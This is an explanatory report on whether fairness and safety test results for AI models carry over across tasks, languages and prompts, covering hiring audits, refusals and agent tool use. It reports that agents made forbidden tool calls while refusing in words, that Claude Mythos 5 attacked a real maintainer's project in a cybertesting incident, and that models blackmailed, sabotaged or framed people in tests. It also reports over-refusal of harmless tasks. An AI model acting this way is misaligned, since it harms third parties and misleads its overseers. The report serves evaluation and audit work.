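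The direction also varied. E5 (small) and Qwen3 favoured feminine profiles in English and masculine ones in the other three languages, although the English moves were tiny. Arctic Embed (medium) leaned towards feminine profiles in Spanish and German. Its moves in French were large but almost balanced between the genders, which looks like instability rather than bias against one gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) had also found that the amount of bias differed between languages, depending on the embedding model.

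Part of the difference comes from how much text has to change. Changing the gender in an English profile alters a few pronouns, while a French profile also needs different job titles and adjective endings, so the signal is much stronger in French. Jouanneau and colleagues think Dutch was stable because it marks gender less and its job titles are increasingly neutral. Some of the Arctic models were trained mainly on English, so they may look stable in other languages because they are barely sensitive to the endings. An employer recruiting in French could learn very little about its search tool from an English test.

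## From answering questions to processing documents and taking actions

Safety tests other than bias tests mostly count how often a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. But customers also use models to process documents and act with tools, and a model's refusal in conversation is a fairly unreliable predictor of what it does in those tasks.

### Refusing to process a document

Whether a model refuses can depend on what it is asked to do with a text. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 would summarise harmful documents that they often refused to translate. One possible explanation is that safety training concentrated on answering questions, while training for usefulness covered many more tasks. But this would not explain why the models treated translation and summarisation differently.

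It is also debatable whether refusing or complying is the mistake. A court may need a threatening letter translated, and a moderator may need one summarised. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts any refusal of a harmless task, such as translating, rephrasing or labelling the sentiment of a text, as an error, however harmful the text. By that standard, some of the refusals to translate would be errors, whereas Fu and colleagues treat the willingness to summarise as the weakness. A customer therefore needs to know which standard a published refusal rate uses.

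*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refused three tasks when the prompt told them to answer as a particular kind of person.

| Task | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how offensive a text is | 14.68% | 0% to 87.36% |
| Rating how polite a text is | 5.64% | 0% to 35.69% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1.37% | 0% to 12.56% |

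One model refused 87.36% of the requests to rate offensiveness, but no model refused more than 12.56% of the questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Testing the first model only on those questions would have given little warning that it was nearly useless for rating offensive posts. The type of task may not be the only cause of the difference, since a dataset for rating offensiveness presumably contains more offensive text.

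The same problem could arise in hiring. If a tool refuses to summarise the résumé of a counsellor who worked with violent offenders, that applicant could miss out on an interview, and a test of harmful questions in chat would not detect this problem.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by opening confidential records or changing a student's grade. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. But people had reworded the requests for the agent, so the tools may not have been the only reason for the difference.

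Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in several versions, including an ordinary chat message and one that gave the model tools and asked it to use them. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, for instance those that asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. On harmless requests, the rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs, depending on the model.

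Their main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

transfer failure = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Llama 3.1 70B refused about 292 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 67 of those 292, a failure rate of 23%. The last column of the table, calculated from the other published rates, shows how often a model made an unsafe call when it had not refused in chat.

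| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, if refused in chat | Unsafe calls, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

The models that refused most often in chat were not consistently the ones that made the fewest unsafe calls. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls nearly twice as often. The rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is about −0.1, though five models are too few to estimate the true correlation reliably.

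Within each of the five models, however, unsafe tool calls were less common on requests the model had refused in chat. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call on those requests as on the others, but the differences in Qwen and Command R are small enough to be due to chance. The instructions may also explain part of the pattern, because some versions reminded the model about safety in both chat and tool use. So a refusal in chat is some evidence about how a model will handle the same request with tools, even if the overall refusal rate is a poor way to choose between models.

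Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring than it looks. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A model that rarely uses its tools will score well on a test like this, but customers who want an agent will probably stop using it.

The system prompt also had a large effect on failure rates. Safety reminders lowered the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's rate from 25% to 49%. A developer's test under one system prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how safely a customer's agent behaves under another.

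Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording along with the tools. The chat versions never mentioned tools, while the other versions named specific ones. As with the bias tests discussed earlier, we can't tell how much of the gap came from each change. The models also made only one round of tool calls, which no software carried out, so the test was very different from an agent working for hours.

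### A weaker internal signal

In the same study, researchers looked for the cause of the gap in the models' internal activations. For each model, they averaged the activations over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a signal linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker on harmful requests when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

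To test whether the weak signal was the whole cause of the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it by replacing its value in the tool version of a request with its value in the matching chat version. This stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls, but only 13% to 34% of those made by the other four models. It mostly did this by preventing the model from calling any tool. Of the calls the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe.

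These results fit poorly with both ideas about dispositions set out at the start. If tool use were unrelated to the disposition that produces refusals in chat, the chat signal should not have predicted unsafe calls. If one disposition controlled both, restoring the signal should have prevented more unsafe calls. The signal may also not represent quite what it appears to, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often rather than less often.

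### Refusing and acting in the same exchange

A model can also refuse a request in words while carrying it out through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for this in six more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave the models mock tools in six fields, such as employment, medicine and computer infrastructure, and scored both the tool calls and the final message in each run.

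When the system prompt stressed safety, Claude made a forbidden call in 1.0% of the cases where it refused in words, the lowest rate of the six models, and DeepSeek did so in 31.3%, the highest. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the rate was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals). Claude's written refusals were therefore a good guide to its actions under the safety prompt, but GPT-5.2's were a very poor guide under the tool-use prompt.

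Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound. The text score came from the model's last message, written after it had finished using its tools. A model might look up some records, find that they are private and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira think exploration is unlikely to explain most cases under the safety prompt, because 76% of them involved just one forbidden call. But we would also expect one lookup followed by a refusal if the model changed course after seeing the data. However, the model already had a warning in the tool descriptions that the data were sensitive. And if the model has already sent an email or transferred money, refusing afterwards does not prevent the action.

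The study also shows how a result carries over between fields when the model acts in all of them. With the neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls more often than the other five models in every field, so an employer who chose it for its record on employment tasks would also have got the best of the six for infrastructure. But Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of the employment runs and only 49% of the infrastructure runs, so the employer would have badly underestimated how often it would make them on infrastructure tasks.

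Claude's lead came mostly from not using tools. It made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models did badly, with only 11% to 24% of those runs free of forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes from avoiding tools rather than from following policy better. That seems a little harsh, since not using tools is often the right response to a harmful request. To distinguish caution about harmful requests from a general reluctance to use tools, we would need to know how readily Claude used the same tools for legitimate work, which Gupta and colleagues reported for Command R.

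Putting a model inside agent software does not always change its answers much, as Gringras found with one of his scaffolds. However, the models in his tests were still only answering questions and did not have to decide whether to take a harmful action.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A tester could also ask a model about its values and hope that the answers predict its choices. Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A stated preference is the principle a model gives when asked a general question, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its decisions about specific situations.

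*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the stated and revealed preferences of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure stated preferences, it asked the models which of two values they favoured in practice. To measure revealed preferences, it presented risky dilemmas and counted how often the models chose an action based on one value over actions based on others. For both models, privacy ranked 14th among the values in stated preferences but first in revealed preferences.

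The rank correlation between stated and revealed values was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With a list of about fifteen values, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in either direction before we can distinguish it from zero. The stated order therefore seems to have given no useful indication of the revealed one, and the negative correlations don't show that the models tended to do the opposite of what they stated.

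Noise can't easily explain this. The paper reports a measure of consistency for each test, which was 0.55 for Claude's stated values and 0.76 for its choices. If we treat these as reliabilities, the expected correlation can be at most √(0.55 × 0.76), or about 0.65. GPT-4o's figures give nearly the same limit. A strong relationship would therefore still have produced a clearly positive correlation.

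The gap can also appear when both questions concern the same situation. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) gives the example of a model that disagreed with the value of social power in a scenario about health in Nigeria, then chose an action that expressed it. Cartagena and Teixeira report that Xu and colleagues found models' words and deeds to be inconsistent in more than 30% of cases.

In all of these studies, the model picks an action from a written description and the action is never carried out, so the "revealed" preferences are still answers to a question, though a more specific one. A model that puts privacy first in written dilemmas may not protect applicants' data when it has access to a database.

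A model's judgement of a particular action, like its general values, may not reliably predict whether it will take that action. In ODCV-Bench, a test that pressures agents to meet performance targets, models recognised their own violations as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases, as Cartagena and Teixeira also recount.

### The AISI incident

An incident in July 2026 let researchers study this gap in a much longer task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left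 internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so one obvious explanation was that it had mistakenly believed they were not real.

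In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run with simulated tools. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue working or asked it about the situation.

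The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. A tester who only asked the model about the attack would have concluded that the clarifications had solved the problem.

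A direct instruction worked much better than the facts did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, but it suggests that Mythos 5 could usually follow an explicit limit even when it did not act on facts that implied it. The instruction was also in the summary, whereas a customer would normally put it in the system prompt or the request.

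Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they stated that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' statements and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm someone, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

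Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". The model often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave this answer more often as its work went on, so a tester who asked about the maintainer before the task began could have got a different answer from one who asked halfway through.

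The models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A direct question makes a model address the harm, but a difficult task may not, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers suspect that alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without knowing more about the training.

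### Newer models and other agent tests

The replay began with an attack already under way. The same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them to find out how often the models would start an attack themselves. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
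|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5 attacked most often and Opus 5.5 never did, as in the replay, but the rates in between did not carry over. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 often continued an attack already in progress, but they almost never got as far as delivering malicious code when they started from an earlier point. Even two agent tests of the same misconduct can therefore give very different rates, depending on where the task starts and what counts as an attack.

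Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5 could therefore look much worse against an easier target. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

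The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish that the models' alignment had improved. GPT-6 Astra's result of 32% is similarly hard to interpret because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated.

These experiments cover only cybersecurity challenges, in which the model is supposed to break into something and the test is whether it chooses the right target. An agent that screens job applicants has no such instruction, so a rate of 60% can't be used to estimate how often it would misuse their data. But the agent could still break a rule that it states correctly when asked. For example, an employer might ask whether it may reject applicants without a recruiter's approval, and it might correctly say no. To find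 out whether it would reject them anyway, the employer would have to give it a backlog of applications, a deadline and a simulated email account, and check which messages it sent.

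## Whether a correction made on one task holds on another

If one disposition produces a model's behaviour on different tasks, a correction to that disposition made on one task should carry over to the others. Correcting a single model is therefore a cleaner test than comparing models, which can't fully settle the question because the models also differ in size, training and general ability.

If a correction fails to carry over to another task, it may have changed only how the model answers one kind of question, and not its underlying disposition. For example, a model that learns to write "they" whenever a question mentions gender may still favour men when it sets salaries. A correction that carries over is therefore more informative than one that does not.

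### Corrections that have to survive further training

Around 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a general language model, meaning they trained it further on examples of a single task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a developer could correct a model's bias once and then fine-tune it for other uses. They corrected a small model, RoBERTa, in two ways. One method penalised it for relying on words such as "Muslim" when detecting hate speech. The other trained a second program to predict attributes such as a person's gender from RoBERTa's internal representations, while training RoBERTa to make that prediction impossible. The researchers then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on a new dataset without further correction.

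The table shows results for hate speech detectors trained on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The score is the sum of the gaps between the false-alarm rate on sentences naming each group and the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer.

| Training | Detector for Gab | Detector for Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Its own dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| The other dataset first, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
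| The other dataset first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Its own dataset only, with correction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement from 20.0 to 12.2, from which Jin and colleagues concluded that the correction carried over, also appears in the second row, where no correction was made. The correction itself accounts for less than two points in each column, which is within the variation between training runs. The evidence is much better when both stages used halves of the same Gab dataset, where the correction lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0.

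Only one of the experiments tested a correction on a different task. The researchers corrected a model while it learned to guess people's occupations from biographies, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On WinoBias, the corrected model was 9.3 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 10.5 points without the correction, and smallest, at 8.0 points, in a model that had never learned to guess occupations. The correction seems to have removed about half of the bias that the occupation training had added.

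Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes a model learns in its original training cause harm after fine-tuning. They found that reducing bias in the original model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing better fine-tuning data is more promising. This makes sense if the model learns the same associations again from the new data. For example, a model fine-tuned on biographies in which nearly all the nurses are women can relearn the link between nursing and women, even if someone carefully removed it beforehand.

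But the original training still mattered. Steed and colleagues also changed how often certain words appeared together in the fine-tuning data, but these simple changes didn't work on a model that had already learned from internet text.

Most customers now use a general model without training it further, so they are less likely to undo a developer's correction. But the developer can't train the model on every task that customers will give it.

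### Alignment training

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues compared ways to correct this behavior. They used three tests in which the model works with tools and can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after different kinds of training.

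| Training examples | Million tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with a good action | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Training on these conversations improved the model's conduct when it acted, even though a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to its tool calls, as the previous section described. The training needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas.

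Besides the three tests, Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

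A misbehaviour rate of 1% is therefore weak evidence about other tasks if the developer achieved it by training the model on examples that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Claude produced the training examples by drafting a response to each user and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training, so the change of task cannot be what made the advice effective. Ethical reasoning had also made the difference for the test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model needs to learn the reasons for an action as well as the action, although the rewriting may have improved the responses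 in other ways too.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed difficult conversations with users. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A model with that rate is still unsafe, but the improvement came from text very different from the test. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

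Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude, so it had less effect when a task led the model away from that character. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training made the models improve slightly faster on the tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

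A model's earlier training can also change what it learns from a correction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Knowing which examples a developer used to correct a model is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave on other tasks.

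Corrections may transfer more broadly when developers select them using several tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once. Across ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging evidence that corrections transfer between tests of the same failure, but it doesn't establish whether training against one failure, such as deception, would also reduce another, such as sycophancy.

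Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account of what Anthropic's interpretability team now studies begins with the need to understand misaligned behaviour. He wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and after Claude models had attacked real people's systems.

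The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues selected methods that had worked surprisingly well, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, whereas Lindsey was describing alignment training more generally. Both imply that when a developer announces a correction, a customer can't assume it has carried over to other tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* shows at most that some corrections carry over from one type of task to another, which would be hard to explain if the model's behaviour on each task arose separately.

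### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

The simplest correction for a hiring tool is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that such instructions nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. The models read real résumés for information technology jobs, with names changed to signal race and gender, and decided whether to interview each applicant. The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results.

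They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The table gives the racial gap in interview rates for four open models when the company was Meta.

| Prompt and correction | Racial gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, anti-bias instruction | Under 2 in every model |
| Company details added, same instruction | Up to 11 |
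| Company details added, instruction and internal edit | Typically under 1, always below 2.5 |

Mistral Small had the largest increase, from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers removed one possible cause, the phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of its culture.

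Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap when the prompt included details about Meta. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this stricter test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed that the correction had failed. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent demographic group changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

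The simple prompt may have partly hidden the bias. If a model accepts nearly everyone, a small preference changes few decisions. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for shortlists, a preference that produces an 11-point gap when the model accepts half of the applicants would produce a gap of just under 3 points when it accepts 95%. The company details may have exposed a preference that the instruction never removed, as well as making the model more biased. To separate these effects, we would need to compare the gaps at the same acceptance rate.

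The internal edit worked differently. Karvonen and Marks took short, invented requests for decisions, such as hiring and credit decisions, and averaged each open model's internal activations over the versions for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they found another for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups:

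edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If versions with White-sounding names average 5 along the direction and versions with Black-sounding names average 3, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.2 and another at 2.9 would both move to 4, so the model could no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and token.

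The correction carried over from the invented requests to real résumés, from one company's details to another's, and to prompts with the top-10% rule. It even worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race only through an alumni group, such as one for Howard or Georgetown University. For most models, the correction only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The drop was 0.1 points for Mistral Small but 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

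Editing a model's internals does not guarantee that the correction will carry over to another task. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who erased part of the racial information in two smaller models. That edit halved the bias but carried over poorly to prompts with a different template. In Karvonen and Marks's own tests, the models always had to answer yes or no. The results are good evidence that their edit survives a change of context, but Karvonen and Marks did not test whether it holds when a model ranks applicants or suggests salaries. An employer that rents a closed model can't make the edit, because it has no access to the activations.

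### Shared representations with different behaviour

A model can use the same internal information on two tasks and still show bias on only one of them. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, searched three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) for an internal direction that represents how expert a person seems. They averaged each model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences from beginners.

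They first used the direction in a question-answering task. Pushing the activations towards "expert" made the language of the models' answers more complex, and pushing them the other way made it simpler. They then had users mention their race, gender or income, which changed the expertise scores measured from the activations. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. But the complexity of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, so a test of the answers alone would have missed the difference.

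Fuentes and Mueller then applied the same direction to a hiring task with 111 résumés. The table shows the share of applicants that each model recommended.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No change | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A direction found in one task could therefore change decisions in another. Yet when the model was not pushed along that direction, hiring rates did not differ significantly between racial groups or between men and women, even though the model's internal signals did. This may be partly because the test was small. If decisions flipped as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's did in Gao and colleagues' audit, a test with 111 pairs of résumés could not reliably detect a gap of 6 percentage points or less.

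The experiment also doesn't show how much the models normally rely on this signal. A strong push along an unrelated direction might change some decisions too. The applicants Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, which suggests that other information mattered more to its normal decisions.

A refusal signal can produce different behaviour when the form of the answer changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two options each. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a single internal feature linked to refusal, and suppressing that feature raised the accuracy to 93%. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed this effect, because the model gave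 wrong answers instead of declining.

A simple formula shows what this implies for transfer:

gap on a task = sensitivity of the task × internal difference between groups

The sensitivity is how strongly the internal difference affects the answer on that task. Suppose the internal difference is 2 units and the sensitivity is 0 for answering questions, 0.5 for a simple hiring prompt and 5 for a detailed one. The first row of the table gives the resulting gaps in percentage points, and the other rows show two possible corrections.

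| Correction | Answering questions | Simple hiring prompt | Detailed hiring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Instruction that works only on the simple prompt | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Edit that halves the internal difference | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

A test with questions finds no gap in any of the three cases, so it can't detect the bias or show whether a correction has worked. An auditor who used only the simple hiring prompt would prefer the instruction, although the edit works much better for an employer who uses the detailed prompt. So a correction can carry over from one task to another even when the test result on one can't be used to predict the result on the other. Harm can carry over in the same way, as the age bias from post-training did in Bone and colleagues' study.

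The formula assumes that one internal difference explains the behaviour, but this assumption is often wrong. Restoring the refusal signal stopped most unsafe tool calls in only one of Gupta and colleagues' five models. The internal difference can also vary with the prompt. In Fuentes and Mueller's question-answering task, stating the user's profession tended to shrink the differences in expertise scores between demographic groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B. An auditor who measured a model's internal bias under one prompt would therefore have to measure it again under another.

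## Testing a model for a new use, and what the law asks

The employer whose model summarised résumés fairly now wants to use the same model to choose whom to interview. The employer needs evidence about that task, and the studies described so far suggest how to collect it.

### Designing the test

The employer should first write down what the model will do. For example, the model might read one résumé and the job advertisement and give a score from 0 to 100, and the employer might then interview the top 10% of applicants. The description should include the prompt, the languages, whether the model sees names, and whether it reasons before answering. It should also include the cutoff, which affects how many outcomes a small bias changes.

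The main test is a name-swap audit in that form, with the employer's own system prompt, job advertisements and company details. Karvonen and Marks found that an anti-bias instruction stopped working once they added such details. The employer should spread the résumés over about five wordings of the prompt and run them in at least one other form, such as a side-by-side ranking. If the results conflict, the employer should approve only the form it tested fully, and test again before changing the tool.

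An audit that finds no bias may be too insensitive to detect it. To check, the employer can plant a bias of known size, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and see whether the audit finds it. For instance, the employer could raise one group's scores until the callback gap is 2 points. This checks only the statistics. To also check the software that inserts the names and reads the answers, the employer could tell the model, in a test copy of the prompt, to add five points for every applicant named Emily.

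The audit also needs a placebo group, in which one White-sounding name replaces another. If decisions flip in 6% of pairs when the name's apparent race changes and in 5% of placebo pairs, most of the flips have nothing to do with race. (Running each prompt twice also helps to find the applicants whose results are fragile, as Nghiem and colleagues suggested for summaries.)

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, show why a baseline is useful. Their automated audit ranked 100 invented applicants for five jobs and tested nine kinds of demographic change. One of its borderline warnings was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic change. The researchers also included unqualified applicants, because an audit of only qualified ones can show who unfairly loses a place but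 not who unfairly gains one.

### How many pairs of résumés

Before collecting data, the employer has to choose the smallest callback gap that would matter. If it interviews about 10% of applicants, a 2-point gap could mean interviewing 10% of one group and 8% of the other. That is a selection ratio of 0.8, which is at the regulators' warning level, so 2 points is too large here. A 1-point gap would give a ratio of about 0.9.

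An equivalence test can show that the gap is inside the margin. If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

pairs = 8.6 × flip rate / margin²

The 8.6 comes from that 80% chance and the usual 5% error rate for each of the two one-sided tests. The flip rate comes from a pilot. If that rate is 4%, the employer needs 8.6 × 0.04 / 0.01² = 3,440 pairs, or 6,880 answers.

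| Flip rate | Pairs for a margin of 2 points | Pairs for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 430 | 1,720 |
| 4% | 860 | 3,440 |
| 8% | 1,720 | 6,880 |
| 15% | 3,225 | 12,900 |

A small bias makes the test harder to pass. With a flip rate of 4% and a true gap of half a point, the employer would need about 9,900 pairs to have the same chance of showing that the gap is under 1 point.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Putting 100 pairs of names on each of 34 résumés produces 3,400 pairs, but only 34 chances of including an applicant near the cutoff, where a name is most likely to matter. An employer that can't write enough résumés can run a smaller audit and report the wider margin it can rule out.

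### Testing the whole pipeline, and testing it again

Small disparities at different stages can add up. Suppose a search tool passes on 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and the model then selects 20% of the White applicants and 17.6% of the Black applicants it receives. The selection ratios are 0.90 and 0.88, so each stage looks acceptable by itself. But 10% of White applicants and 7.9% of Black applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.79. The employer therefore needs to run some test applications through every stage, from the software that extracts text from a résumé to the recruiter who reads the output.

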